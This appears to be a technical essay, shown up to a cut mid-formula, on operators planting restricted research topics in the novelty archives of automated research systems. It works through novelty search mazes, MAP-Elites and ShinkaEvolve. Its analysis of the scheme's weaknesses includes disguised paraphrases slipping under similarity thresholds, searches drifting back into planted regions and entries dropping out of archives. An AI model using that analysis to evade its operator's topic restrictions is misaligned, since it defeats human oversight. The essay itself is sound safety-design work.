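# Planting restricted research topics in novelty archives so that they count as already explored

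## How novelty is scored, and the proposal to plant restricted topics

An automated research system is a program, now usually built around one or more large language models (LLMs), that proposes research ideas, runs experiments on some of them and writes up the results. Most of these systems assess whether an idea is new. Some compute a *novelty score*, a number measuring how much a candidate idea differs from the entries in a stored record. Others run a *novelty check*, a pipeline step that accepts an idea as new or rejects it. In both cases, the result depends on what the record contains, and the operator can often edit the record.

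This scoring could be used as a safety measure. Suppose the operator wants the system to stay away from some line of research, a *restricted topic*. The operator could add descriptions of that research, called *planted entries*, to the record as if somebody had already done it. Ideas on the topic would then score as unoriginal, and the system would work on other topics. Nobody appears to have published an implementation, so every claim about how well planting works is an inference from systems built for other purposes.

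### Why systems score novelty, and against what

LLMs produce research ideas quickly and cheaply, but evaluating their novelty is the hard part, according to *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025). Experiments cost far more than ideas, so the ideas need to be sorted first. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the novelty check as the step that determines which ideas receive compute and human attention.

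Another, older reason comes from evolutionary computation. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, an algorithm that selects candidates that differ from earlier ones, regardless of how close they come to a goal. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) recounts that novelty search found good solutions faster and more consistently than goal-directed evolution on deceptive tasks, where apparent progress leads to a dead end.

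Novelty search needs an *archive*, a stored record of the system's own earlier outputs. The archive normally starts empty, and a new behaviour enters it if its novelty score exceeds a threshold. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) describes the archive as keeping track of explored areas and pushing the search towards less visited ones. Some LLM-based systems keep archives too. In the survey of pipelines by Liu and colleagues, DeepScientist evaluates each hypothesis against a memory of its own findings, and a pipeline by Chenglei Si and colleagues discards ideas that too closely resemble others it has generated.

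More often, though, systems compare ideas with other people's work. The *reference pool* is the set of papers or texts that a novelty check may compare an idea with, typically a handful of abstracts retrieved from a literature database. A system can have such a pool without measuring its ideas against it. AI-Researcher, for example, starts with a set of reference papers on disk but chooses an idea by asking a model to pick the most novel of five. It computes no similarity to the papers, so there is no score for planted entries to lower.

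### Three ways of comparing

The first method uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text, chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are largely unrelated. One minus the similarity can serve as a novelty score. When the archive has many entries, a system may average this score over the nearest few.

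*Semantic Textual Similarity*, a documentation page for the Sentence Transformers embedding library, offers a harmless example. Suppose the archive holds one entry, "The weather is lovely today." The candidate "It's so sunny outside!" has a similarity of 0.666 to that entry, and "He drove to the stadium." has a similarity of 0.105.

Word overlap is a cruder measure. A common version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The weather sentence and the sunny one share none of their nine distinct words, so their overlap is 0. The weather sentence and the stadium sentence share one of nine, "the", so their overlap is 0.11 and they count as the closer match. Deleting common words such as "the" brings both overlaps to 0, which removes the absurd ranking but still leaves the paraphrase undetected.

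An *LLM judge* is a language model asked to decide whether an idea matches existing work, usually after reading entries retrieved by a search step. In some pipelines, the judge decides whether any retrieved paper addresses the same problem with the same approach, while CoI-Agent requires a match that Liu and colleagues describe as near plagiarism. In their own module, a model grades how far an earlier claim covers a new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage), and a grade g is converted into a coverage of (g − 1)/4. Someone using this scale might give the sunny weather sentence a 3 or a 4, since sunny weather is usually lovely but lovely weather need not be sunny, and would give the stadium sentence a 1.

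| Candidate, scored against "The weather is lovely today." | Novelty by embedding | Novelty by word overlap | Novelty by LLM judge (illustrative grades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's so sunny outside!" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| "He drove to the stadium." | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

If the weather sentence were a planted entry, it would make the paraphrase count as already explored when an embedding or a judge scores novelty, but it would have no effect under word overlap. How well planting works therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the planted text.

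### The proposal

N(x, A) is the novelty score of a candidate x against a record A. The operator writes a set P of planted entries and adds it to A, leaving the scoring formula, the threshold, the model and its instructions unchanged. The system now computes N(x, A ∪ P), so candidates that resemble the planted entries score lower, which reduces the incentive to enter the restricted area.

Suppose kite stability stands in for a restricted topic. The operator adds a few hundred abstracts about kite tails, bridles and gusts to the reference pool. When the system proposes an experiment on tail length, the novelty check finds a planted abstract that covers it, and the system drops the idea. In a system with an archive, the planted entries would be there before the first round of search, so kite experiments would not look new even at the start, when everything else does.

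The idea has some theoretical basis. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines novelty relative to an observer who has watched a system's past outputs and tries to predict the next ones. The worse the observer predicts an output, the more novel it is. If the system is what the paper calls learnable, a longer history makes any given output easier to predict. Planting lengthens the history with outputs that the system never produced. The paper does not discuss this use of its definition, but the calculation is the same wherever the history came from.

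Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a similar precedent. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes exploration bonuses, which are added to the ordinary reward and are larger in unfamiliar situations. One simple bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the program has visited a situation. When situations rarely repeat exactly, some methods estimate n from visits to similar situations, so a situation the program has never met can count as partly familiar. Planting relies on the same effect, because an entry in the archive also makes similar topics count as less novel.

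### Why it appeals, and where the appeal weakens

Planting takes little work to set up, requiring only some text and write access to the record. Liu and colleagues tabulate 16 pipelines and mark 12 as having a point where an outside component could take over the novelty judgement or its source material. The exceptions include judges that search the live web. The operator does not control the pages these judges retrieve, so planting text there would mean publishing it.

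Planting also needs no refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. *SafeScientist*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, presents a research system that refuses high-risk tasks and maintains safety oversight throughout the research process. *SciTrace* (2026) builds on that system by adding safety reasoning at every change of stage and every use of a tool. Both systems have to recognise danger and stop it, whereas planting does not require the model to know that the topic is sensitive.

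In some systems, planting restricted topics changes what the system is rewarded for, whereas a filter only blocks the result afterwards. This is the most interesting reason to plant them, but it doesn't apply to every system. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an LLM judge with web search had to rate a proposal's surprise above 60 before an automated researcher could use it in training. A rejection used up only one iteration and left the objective of the search unchanged, and the researcher could resubmit without limit. Planted entries would therefore act as a blocklist for such a judge, and a restricted idea would get through if the judge failed to match a single wording of it, even if nothing in the system intended evasion.

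In the same experiment, the filter pushed the search towards much less familiar methods, yet the filtered run beat the unfiltered one at reducing sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and matched it on power seeking. This is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that a novelty requirement can redirect a research system without ruining its results. The experiment did not test whether such a requirement can steer the system away from one chosen topic.

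Even where novelty contributes to the reward, it is rarely the whole reward, so planting a topic reduces the reward for originality but not the reward for usefulness. In the formula e + i, a hundred planted visits would cut the bonus for a first real visit from 1 to about 0.1 without changing e. If a restricted topic is likely to yield a large e, the system still has a strong incentive to explore it. The same is presumably true of DeepScientist, which rates hypotheses for utility and quality as well as exploration.

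### How far the idea exists in print

Searches of the preprint literature and the open web in October 2026 found no system that plants restricted topics to lower their novelty scores. The searches did not cover discussion forums separately, and someone may well have suggested the idea there.

The closest published statement comes from Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Position* argues that safety must precede the deployment of open-ended AI agents, which keep generating new and learnable outputs without a fixed goal. Such agents seek diversity, which can lead them into unsafe regions. One remedy the paper suggests is to confine exploration to a small neighbourhood around behaviours already known to be safe. This would require novelty metrics that measure both difference from past outputs and "proximity to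 safety constraints". Where nobody can state the constraints formally, LLM judges could estimate novelty and risk together.

Sheth and colleagues' proposal has a similar aim to planting but works differently. It replaces the scoring rule with one that includes a term for danger, starting from what is safe and treating distance from it as a sign of possible danger. Planting keeps the old rule and adds false entries to the archive for forbidden topics, leaving everything else open. Sheth and colleagues' approach is therefore better for an operator who fails to foresee a danger.

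Other work is less closely related. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) assigns negative value to novelty in general, on the ground that agents come to harm in unfamiliar situations. Planting would instead make a chosen area look familiar and keep novelty attractive everywhere else. Liu's *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory* (2026), a single-author preprint with simulated results, turns past failures into rules that later agents inherit, but the rules block actions outright.

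*A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (2024) comes closest to this mechanism, though it has nothing to do with safety. It studies reinforcement learners that start with previously collected data. In its simulations, the learners explored more in the regions that the data covered poorly. The purpose was to avoid wasting effort on what the data already showed, but the preloaded records also steered the search, which is the effect someone planting restricted topics would want. However, those records were real and carried information about rewards as well as coverage.

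### Four tests

Planting must pass four tests to work, and a system could do well on any one of them while failing the other three.

*Coverage* is how fully the entries span the restricted area. A planted entry lowers the scores of ideas near it but doesn't affect distant ones. An operator who plants abstracts on kite tails and bridles may not think of kites that change shape in flight. Sheth and colleagues argue that the failures of open-ended systems are hard to list in advance because these systems generate things outside the original design. An operator deciding which entries to plant faces the same difficulty. Patchy coverage might even backfire, because if planted entries drive a search towards what they cover poorly, the gaps inside a restricted area could become its most attractive parts (this is an inference). An archive entry also doesn't guarantee that a search stays away. Salehi,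 Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, dispute the common explanation that archives stop a search from returning to areas it has already explored, and show with small worked examples that an archive can enable such returns.

*Robustness* concerns whether reworded ideas still match. A *disguise* is a reworded or restructured version of existing work that keeps its core contribution. For example, a proposal about kite tails could be phrased as "Passive damping of oscillation in tethered flexible aerofoils" and share no words with the planted abstract except perhaps "of" and "in". Embeddings help with this, but only when the similarity score is above the threshold. The pipeline by Si and colleagues counts two ideas as duplicates when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.8, using an embedding model of the same family as the one in the weather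 example. The sunny sentence scored 0.666, so it would have passed as new. Research proposals are longer and may behave differently, but the example shows that a plain paraphrase can score well below the cut-off.

Another measure is *precision*, or whether permitted work survives. A *false alarm* is the rejection of an idea that is in fact new. Planting produces false alarms on purpose, since the operator wants restricted ideas rejected even though they may well be new, but the scoring rule does not distinguish these from unwanted false alarms. Under any score based on distance to the nearest entries, adding entries can lower a candidate's score and can never raise it, so research on sails or weather balloons may lose out because it resembles research on kites. Stricter thresholds catch more disguised restricted ideas but also reject more permitted work. Under an LLM judge that reads only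 the top ten search results, planted abstracts might crowd out a genuine earlier paper, and an unoriginal idea could pass because its source was missing from those results.

The last test is *confidentiality*, whether the entries stay secret. A collection of planted entries describes in one place the research that the operator most wants left alone, which makes it a possible *information hazard*, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Restricting access to the file may not be enough, because the system's responses depend on its contents. If the system repeatedly rejects an idea as already done when it appears nowhere in the literature, the rejections are a clue that the topic is restricted. Confidentiality also conflicts with coverage and robustness. A vague entry about "objects on strings" reveals little but matches kites badly, while an entry detailed enough to match every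 disguised version of the topic may amount to a set of instructions.

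## Novelty search in a maze, with a planted region

A maze is a good setting for studying coverage because every place where a robot can stop has coordinates, so we can calculate how far the effect of a planted entry reaches. The planted room below is a worked example added to a published experiment, and anything it suggests about research systems is an inference.

### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, gave a simulated robot a fixed time to get from a starting point to a goal. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, four detect the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turns the readings into movement. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produces the networks. It starts with simple networks, selects high scorers from a population of 250, changes them at random and gradually makes them larger.

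The obvious way to score a robot is by how close it finishes to the goal. But both test mazes have dead ends that lead close to the goal, and a robot stuck in one of them can score better than a robot partway along the correct route. Novelty search leaves the goal out of the score. It summarises each run in a *behaviour descriptor*, a list of numbers, which in this experiment contains only the coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. The novelty score is the mean distance from that place to the k nearest neighbours:

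ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new robot, and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population combined. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. Robots that stop where few others have stopped score highly and reproduce. A robot whose score exceeds an admission threshold, initially 6.0, also enters the archive permanently.

| Basis of selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, mean evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved |
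|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal did no better than random selection, while novelty search almost always succeeded, after 35,109 evaluations on average. The novelty score depends only on the archive and the current population, so an operator who can edit the archive has a lot of influence over the search. This makes the maze a more favourable case for planting than a research system that also rewards usefulness.

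### Planting a room

Suppose the hard maze has a side room that robots should avoid. Before the first generation, the operator adds the coordinates of points inside the room to the archive. This does not require any robot to have been there, and the coordinates contain no instructions for reaching the room. (A description of a research topic usually does contain some.)

A robot stops in the room, 0.5 units from a planted entry. All its real neighbours are 10 units away, so without planting it would score 10. With one planted entry, it scores (0.5 + 14 × 10)/15 = 9.37, so a single entry hardly makes the room less attractive to the search.

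More generally, if m planted entries lie at distance p and the real neighbours lie at distance D, the score is

ρ = D − (m/k)(D − p), for m up to k.

Each planted entry lowers the score by 0.63 in this example. Seven lower it to 5.57, and fifteen lower it to 0.5. Lehman and Stanley use squared distances, which would change the numbers but barely change the proportions. One planted entry would then lower the score from 100 to 93.35. With either distance, one entry out of fifteen can never remove more than a fifteenth of the score.

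With k = 1, only the nearest neighbour counts, and one planted entry is enough to bring the score down to 0.5. The duplicate filter in the pipeline by Si and colleagues effectively works this way, so one well-placed entry should have its full effect there. The disadvantage is that a single real entry has the same effect, so an area looks explored after one robot has visited it once.

Distances between stopping places also ignore walls. If a permitted corridor shares a wall with the forbidden room, the planted entries lower novelty scores in the corridor too. An operator could leave the strip along the wall unplanted, but then that strip would be the most novel part of the room.

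The admission threshold does not keep robots out of the room. If seven planted entries lower a robot's score to 5.57, just below a threshold of 6.0, the robot does not enter the archive, but it stays in the population and can still reproduce if its competitors score even lower. The threshold may also change during the search. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018), which uses novelty search to map these computers' behaviour, raises the threshold by 20% when more than ten candidates enter the archive in an update interval and lowers it by 5% when none do. Under this rule, a robot with seven planted neighbours would qualify after two intervals without admissions, and a robot with fifteen would qualify after 49.

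### How many entries a region needs

A planted entry affects only robots that stop near it. Let r be the distance within which an entry lowers the novelty score enough for a stopping point to count as already explored, and let R be the radius of the forbidden region. The operator has to place entries so that every point of the region is within r of at least one of them, which amounts to covering a ball of radius R with smaller balls of radius r.

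The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the dth power of its radius, so the region has (R/r)^d times the volume of one small ball. The operator therefore needs at least (R/r)^d entries, and in practice more, because the small balls overlap and stick out at the edges. If R = 5r, this lower bound is 5² = 25 entries in two dimensions and 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, in ten.

These figures assume k = 1, where one nearby entry is enough. With k = 15, every point needs fifteen planted entries within r to guarantee a score of r or less. That multiplies the minimum by fifteen, to 375 in two dimensions and about 146 million in ten. An operator who accepts a smaller reduction in novelty scores can plant fewer.

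Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but research proposals probably do not vary independently in all of them, so planting may still be feasible. A further experiment by Lehman and Stanley suggests that the number of dimensions alone can be misleading. They recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the hard maze without a significant loss of performance. They attribute this to NEAT starting with small networks, which leads the search to find simple routes before chaotic ones. This suggests that the number of planted entries an operator needs depends on how many ways the restricted ideas really vary, which could be far fewer than the embedding's dimensions but could also be well above two.

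The longer descriptor creates a different problem because it records the whole route, so it distinguishes robots that a descriptor of the stopping place alone would treat as identical. A robot that enters the forbidden room from an unexpected direction may therefore be far from every planted entry. The same would presumably happen with a research proposal that reaches a restricted result by an unfamiliar method, if the embedding reflects the method as well as the result.

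With a coarser descriptor, fewer planted entries are needed to cover a region. Lehman and Stanley also divided the maze into a grid and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. With a four-by-four grid, the search needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as before. With a grid of eight by eight or finer, performance was largely unaffected. If the forbidden room lay within one square of such a grid, fifteen copies of a single entry would bring its score to zero, but any permitted area in the same square would also score zero.

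High-dimensional spaces may weaken planting in another way. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) point out in *BR-NS* that as the number of dimensions grows, the nearest neighbour is often hardly closer than the furthest one. If ordinary neighbours are 10 units away and even closely related planted entries are 9.8 units away, fifteen planted entries lower the score only from 10 to 9.8. An operator could compensate with a stricter cut-off, but it would have to separate nearly identical scores.

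### Why the search comes back

Planted entries lower the forbidden room's novelty score, but they don't keep the search out permanently, even if they cover the room perfectly. As robots explore the permitted parts of the maze, those parts fill with real entries and their scores fall, while the forbidden room stays at 0.5. Once the permitted parts score below 0.5, the forbidden room is the most novel place in the maze, and the search will enter it.

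This assumes that novelty search returns to places it has already covered, and there is good evidence that it does. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) ran novelty search for 1,000 generations on the hard maze, a robot arm pushing a ball and a simple mathematical problem. Long after the search had covered the reachable area, new robots still ended up far from where their parents had stopped, and few robots survived for long. Their explanation is that recently visited areas become crowded and lose novelty, so areas the search left some time ago score higher and the population moves back into them.

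The worked examples in the 2022 note by Salehi and colleagues show how an archive can cause such returns. In the main one, every possible behaviour is a point on a spiral. Random changes and straight-line distances both favoured the outer turns, and without an archive the search stayed near the outer edge. With an unlimited archive, entries built up there until the inner turns scored higher. The population then moved inwards and back outwards, in smaller and smaller swings, until the search had covered the whole spiral.

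Planted entries would be subject to the same pressure. The operator should be able to maintain the discount by adding entries to the room as the rest of the archive grows, but would have to do so indefinitely. Changing the scoring rule so that the search never returns, or stopping the archive from changing, would be simpler. Doncieux and colleagues tried something close to each, for other reasons.

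Their alternative scoring rule draws an outline around everything the search has explored. A robot scores higher the farther outside the outline it lands and gets a negative score if it lands inside, which strongly discourages returning to explored areas. In their experiments, the population moved to the edge of the reachable area and stayed there, and its offspring became less varied. The rule would also work badly with planting, because an outline that includes a distant forbidden room also encloses everything between that room and the explored area.

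In another experiment, they ran novelty search normally for a while, saved the archive and population as a fixed comparison set, and started again with random robots. The robots soon produced varied offspring again in runs where the comparison set kept updating, but not in runs with the fixed set. Freezing the archive would stop the planted room from becoming relatively more attractive, but this result suggests it would also spoil the exploration the operator wanted to keep.

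The argument that the search eventually returns is strongest in a closed space. Lehman and Stanley also tested the hard maze with two outer walls removed, so that robots could wander into a large empty area. There was always somewhere new to stop outside, so a planted room might never have become the most novel place. Research ideas may be more like this open maze, which would help planting. But novelty search solved the open maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2. A space with endless new places may keep a search away from anything useful as well as from a forbidden room.

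### When entries drop out

So far the planted entries have stayed in the archive permanently. Many systems limit the archive's size, because finding nearest neighbours takes longer as it grows. In one variant, Lehman and Stanley kept only 250 entries and replaced the oldest with each new one. This version solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, with no significant change in speed.

Removing the oldest entries first would defeat planting, because the entries that the operator adds before the search begins are the oldest. If there are fifteen of them, the first fifteen admissions after the archive fills up remove them all.

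Some systems remove entries at random instead, as Salehi and colleagues did on the spiral. With random removal in an archive of 250, about 37% of the planted entries would survive 250 replacements, leaving five or six of the original fifteen. The room in the worked example would then score about 6.5 instead of 0.5. Exempting planted entries from removal would prevent this and is easy to program, but they would still take up space. The 375 entries needed for a small two-dimensional region would not fit in this archive.

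Making the archive large enough is difficult. On the spiral, archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small to bring the search back from the outer edge, and consistent success required more than 1,000. The BR-NS paper tested a four-legged robot in a large maze, with a descriptor of 32 numbers and archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries. The novelty of earlier populations fell at first, then rose again as the archive lost its record of where they had been, in one example to above its original value. Larger archives did better, but each experiment was run only three times. If regions the search actually visited can become novel again with archives of this size, regions marked by unprotected planted entries presumably can too.

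BR-NS, the method the paper is named after, uses two neural networks instead of an archive. The first has fixed random weights and converts each behaviour descriptor into another list of numbers. The second is trained to reproduce the first network's output for behaviours the search has encountered. The novelty score is the squared distance between the two outputs, which should be small for familiar behaviours and large for those the second network has not been trained on.

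To plant a room in this system, the operator would train the second network on behaviours that end there. One advantage is that the score is not averaged over fifteen neighbours, so a single well-learned behaviour could score close to zero. But the operator can no longer say how far the effect extends, because that depends on how the network generalises. Salehi and colleagues note that the space in which the network measures novelty need not preserve the structure of the original space, so a point just beside a planted behaviour might score much higher than expected.

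The effect of planting may also fade. BR-NS empties its training data after every generation, so the network would train on a planted behaviour only once unless the operator supplied it again each time, and later training could undo the effect. In the experiment with the four-legged robot, behaviours from earlier generations mostly stayed familiar, and BR-NS did better in this respect than any of the three archives. This is encouraging, but the search may have retrained the network on those behaviours by returning to the same areas. If planting works, robots rarely enter the forbidden room, so the network would get little of this retraining there.

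### Using a hard constraint instead

Novelty search can also exclude behaviours outright. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) describes a variant that sets the novelty score to zero for any individual that fails a minimal criterion. In the maze, the criterion could be that the robot must not stop in the forbidden room. A robot that stops there scores zero, no matter how large k is or how crowded the rest of the maze becomes.

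The usual criteria concern performance. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* uses a threshold that rises with a chosen percentile of the population's fitness and never falls. A planted discount, by contrast, weakens during the search unless the operator renews it.

*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the problem of a forbidden region. It builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the space of behaviours into cells, keeps the best candidate found for each and creates new candidates from the ones it has kept. Archive entries therefore become parents, which changes what a planted entry would do. Each candidate is a small network for controlling a machine. The safe version counts the time steps that each candidate is predicted to spend in an unsafe zone and keeps the candidate with the lowest count in each cell. Only candidates with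 a count of zero can become parents, and if there are too few of them, the algorithm fills the remaining places with random candidates.

One test used a pendulum with two joints and gave more reward the higher its tip rose. The zone above a certain height was unsafe, so the reward pulled the search towards the area it was supposed to avoid. This resembles a restricted topic that would be very useful to pursue. The pendulum spent 25.6% of its time in the unsafe zone with ordinary MAP-Elites and 1.1% with the safe version, but the average reward fell from 2.12 to 1.64. In a test with a simpler pendulum, unsafe time fell from 3.0% to 0.6% and the reward improved slightly.

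Even a hard constraint did not eliminate unsafe time. The program plans with a learned model of the pendulum, and if the model wrongly predicts that a movement is safe, the constraint does not block it. A constraint on research topics would presumably have the same weakness when the system misjudged an idea's topic.

Paolo and colleagues assume that the operator can supply a formula for what counts as unsafe. This is easy in a maze, where anyone who can plant coordinates inside a room can also write a test for stopping there, so planting has no advantage over the test. Such a test is much harder to write for research topics, and collecting examples may be easier.

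But an operator with enough examples to plant could also use them to build a hard constraint. The system would keep the examples in a separate list and give a score of zero to any candidate within distance r of one of them. Averaging over fifteen neighbours or crowding elsewhere would not change that score, and the list would not lose entries when the archive filled up. The operator would still have to cover the region, but would need only one example within r of each point, whereas planting with k = 15 needs fifteen nearby.

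Planting still has two advantages over a constraint. It requires access only to the record, while a constraint requires changing the scoring code. It also disrupts the search less. Lehman and Stanley attribute much of novelty search's success to stepping stones, behaviours that are useless in themselves but lead to better ones. A robot that stops in the forbidden room might be the ancestor of one that passes through it and reaches the goal. A constraint removes that robot from the breeding population, whereas planting only discounts its score, so it can sometimes reproduce. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the operator objects only to research that ends in the restricted area or also to research that passes through it.

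## Systems that build new ideas out of their archive

Novelty search breeds from its current population, so a planted entry in its archive serves only as a point of comparison. Other systems also build new ideas from their archives. In those systems, a planted entry might make a restricted idea look less original but also help the system produce it. Everything below about planting is again an inference from how the systems work.

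### A grid that breeds from its entries

The simplest case is MAP-Elites, the grid algorithm on which Guided Safe Shooting builds. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents it as a way to find the best solution of every kind instead of one best solution overall. The user chooses a performance measure and a few features, and dividing each feature into steps gives a grid of cells. For kites, performance could be flying time, and the features tail length and sail area.

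The algorithm generates some random designs and puts each in the cell that matches its features. It then picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the design there, sometimes mixing in parts of a second design. If the cell that matches the copy's features is empty or holds a worse design, the copy goes there, replacing any design already there. This repeats until time runs out.

Suppose long-tailed kites are restricted, and the operator fills the 20 cells for long tails with planted designs before the search begins. The algorithm never measures distances between designs, so the planted entries can't lower a novelty score. Their effect depends on the performance that the operator records for them. If those figures are accurate, a long-tailed kite that performs better than the planted design in its cell replaces it, and may later be replaced by a better one. The planted designs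 then act as a minimum standard, and the search ends up with better restricted kites than the operator supplied.

If the operator records impossibly high figures for the planted designs, nothing can displace them, but they can still be used as parents. With 20 planted designs among 60 filled cells, a third of all new designs would be altered copies of a planted kite. Many of these would also have long tails, so they would use up an evaluation without entering the grid. Others would enter nearby permitted cells and keep whatever made the planted designs fly.

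There may be a way around this, because Mouret and Clune's pseudocode stores performances and designs in two separate tables. The operator could enter an unbeatable performance for each restricted cell and leave the design blank. No new design could take the cell, and it would contain nothing to breed from. The operator would not have to describe any long-tailed kites, and the block would not weaken as the rest of the grid filled up, unlike the discount in the maze.

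This amounts to a hard constraint, so it also removes possible ancestors of permitted designs. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than separate searches for each cell did. Closing 20 cells may therefore make some of the permitted kites worse.

### An archive that a language model reads

MAP-Elites alters designs at random. In newer systems that evolve programs, an LLM reads existing programs and writes the next one, so a planted entry could pass on an idea even if none of its code survived. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is an open-source example. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report that it found a new best solution to a circle-packing problem after trying only 150 programs, while comparable systems typically need thousands.

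Each round begins with the choice of a parent from one of several islands, which are subpopulations that evolve separately. The probability of choosing program i is proportional to

wᵢ = σ(λ(Fᵢ − M)) · 1/(1 + nᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is the program's fitness (its score on the task), M is the median fitness, and nᵢ is the number of offspring the program already has. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and λ, which was 10 in the circle-packing runs, controls how steeply it rises. The system also picks some programs as inspirations. In the circle-packing runs, it picked four at random from the archive and two from the top performers.

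An LLM then receives the parent and the inspirations. It edits the parent, rewrites it or combines it with another program from the archive. Before running the new program, the system embeds its code and compares it with programs on the same island. If the highest cosine similarity exceeds 0.95, an LLM judge decides whether the new program is meaningfully different. Programs that pass are run, scored and stored for later rounds.

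Planted entries would have very little effect under this novelty check. The threshold of 0.95 catches near-copies, and only programs that exceed it go to the judge. The judge can clear a program that the embedding flagged, but cannot catch a disguised one that the embedding missed. Sakana AI's *Automated Scientific Evolution*, the documentation for the 2026 release, describes an even weaker default check, with a threshold of 0.99 and no judge unless the user adds one.

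According to *ShinkaEvolve*, Sakana AI's own summary, the check serves its purpose of avoiding wasted evaluations on minor variations. When Lange and colleagues compared versions of the system on circle packing, the embedding filter improved results substantially and the judge improved them marginally. But a filter that removes near-copies may do nothing to keep a search away from a topic.

A planted program could easily become a parent. To encourage exploration, the second factor in the formula gives more weight to programs with few offspring, and a planted program starts with none. Suppose fitness runs from 0 to 1. A planted program at the median has a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while a real program 0.2 above the median with four offspring has a weight of 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.18. The system would be almost three times as likely to choose the planted one, which would send the search into the restricted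 area.

Planted programs could also serve as inspirations. If they make up a tenth of the archive and each prompt includes four programs drawn at random, more than a third of prompts will contain at least one planted program. That is over 50 times in a run of 150 rounds.

In the programming contests, one of the paper's four applications, planted entries could have influenced the runs only by supplying material. These runs used no embedding model and so had no novelty filter, but their prompts still included inspirations from the archive. The starting material also seems to have mattered, since the new programs stayed close to the solutions the researchers had supplied, and Lange and colleagues suggest that the system may have overfitted to them. A planted entry would presumably have a weaker influence, because everything that follows descends from a starting program.

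The operator could record a low fitness for planted programs. A fitness 0.5 below the median reduces the first factor in the formula to 0.007, so these programs would almost never become parents. But the archive has a fixed size (40 programs in the circle-packing runs) and by default keeps the fittest, so they would soon drop out. It is unclear whether they would still count in comparisons, because the main text describes comparisons with the whole island subpopulation, whereas a figure caption mentions the archive. If the main text is right, a dropped entry might still block near-copies without supplying any material, as the operator wants, but if the caption is right, it would have no effect.

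Another difficulty is that ShinkaEvolve compares code with code. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, a planted entry would have to be almost the same program as the one it is meant to block. The operator would have to write most of the restricted program and store it where an LLM looks for examples. Breaking one line would stop the program from working while keeping the similarity high, but an LLM could probably repair it.

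A separate list, consulted only during the novelty check, would avoid most of these problems. The system would still draw parents and inspirations from the archive, so entries on the list would not appear in the prompts that produce new programs. They also would not lose their places to fitter programs. The list would apply to every island, whereas a planted program counts only on its own island.

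The list could also have its own threshold. Program evolution depends on small changes, so lowering the general threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 would probably reject many useful refinements. A lower threshold for the list alone would affect only programs that resemble restricted ones, but, as with a hard constraint, the operator would have to change the code.

### Ideas assembled from published concepts

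ShinkaEvolve reuses whole programs. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a research literature into small pieces and recombines them to look for directions that make sense given existing work but that current researchers are unlikely to propose.

The corpus contains 16,068 papers about language models. An LLM summarises the methods in each paper and extracts short statements of individual techniques or mechanisms, about 82,000 in total. A clustering algorithm groups statements with similar embeddings, and an LLM writes one description for each group. This produces 273 *idea atoms*, and the average paper contains a little over three. One atom, for example, describes improving a model's instructions by having an LLM criticise the results and rewrite the instructions accordingly.

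The system scores combinations of atoms in two ways. The *coherence* score C(S) estimates how plausibly the atoms in a set S could occur together in one paper. A small neural network learns from the corpus to predict each atom in a paper from the atoms before it, and the score is the average log probability:

C(S) = (1/|S|) · [log p(a₁) + log p(a₂ | a₁) + …]

The *availability* score A(S) estimates whether existing researchers are in a position to propose the combination. Each author has a repertoire, which is the set of atoms in all their papers. In training, the system sets aside a few atoms from an author's repertoire and learns to match them with the rest of that author's work. To score a new combination, the system measures its similarity to 39,791 author profiles and takes the median of the ten highest values. Using the median prevents one author with very wide interests from making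 a combination count as available.

The ranking rewards high coherence and low availability:

F(S) = (1 − β) · z_C(S) + β · z_U(S)

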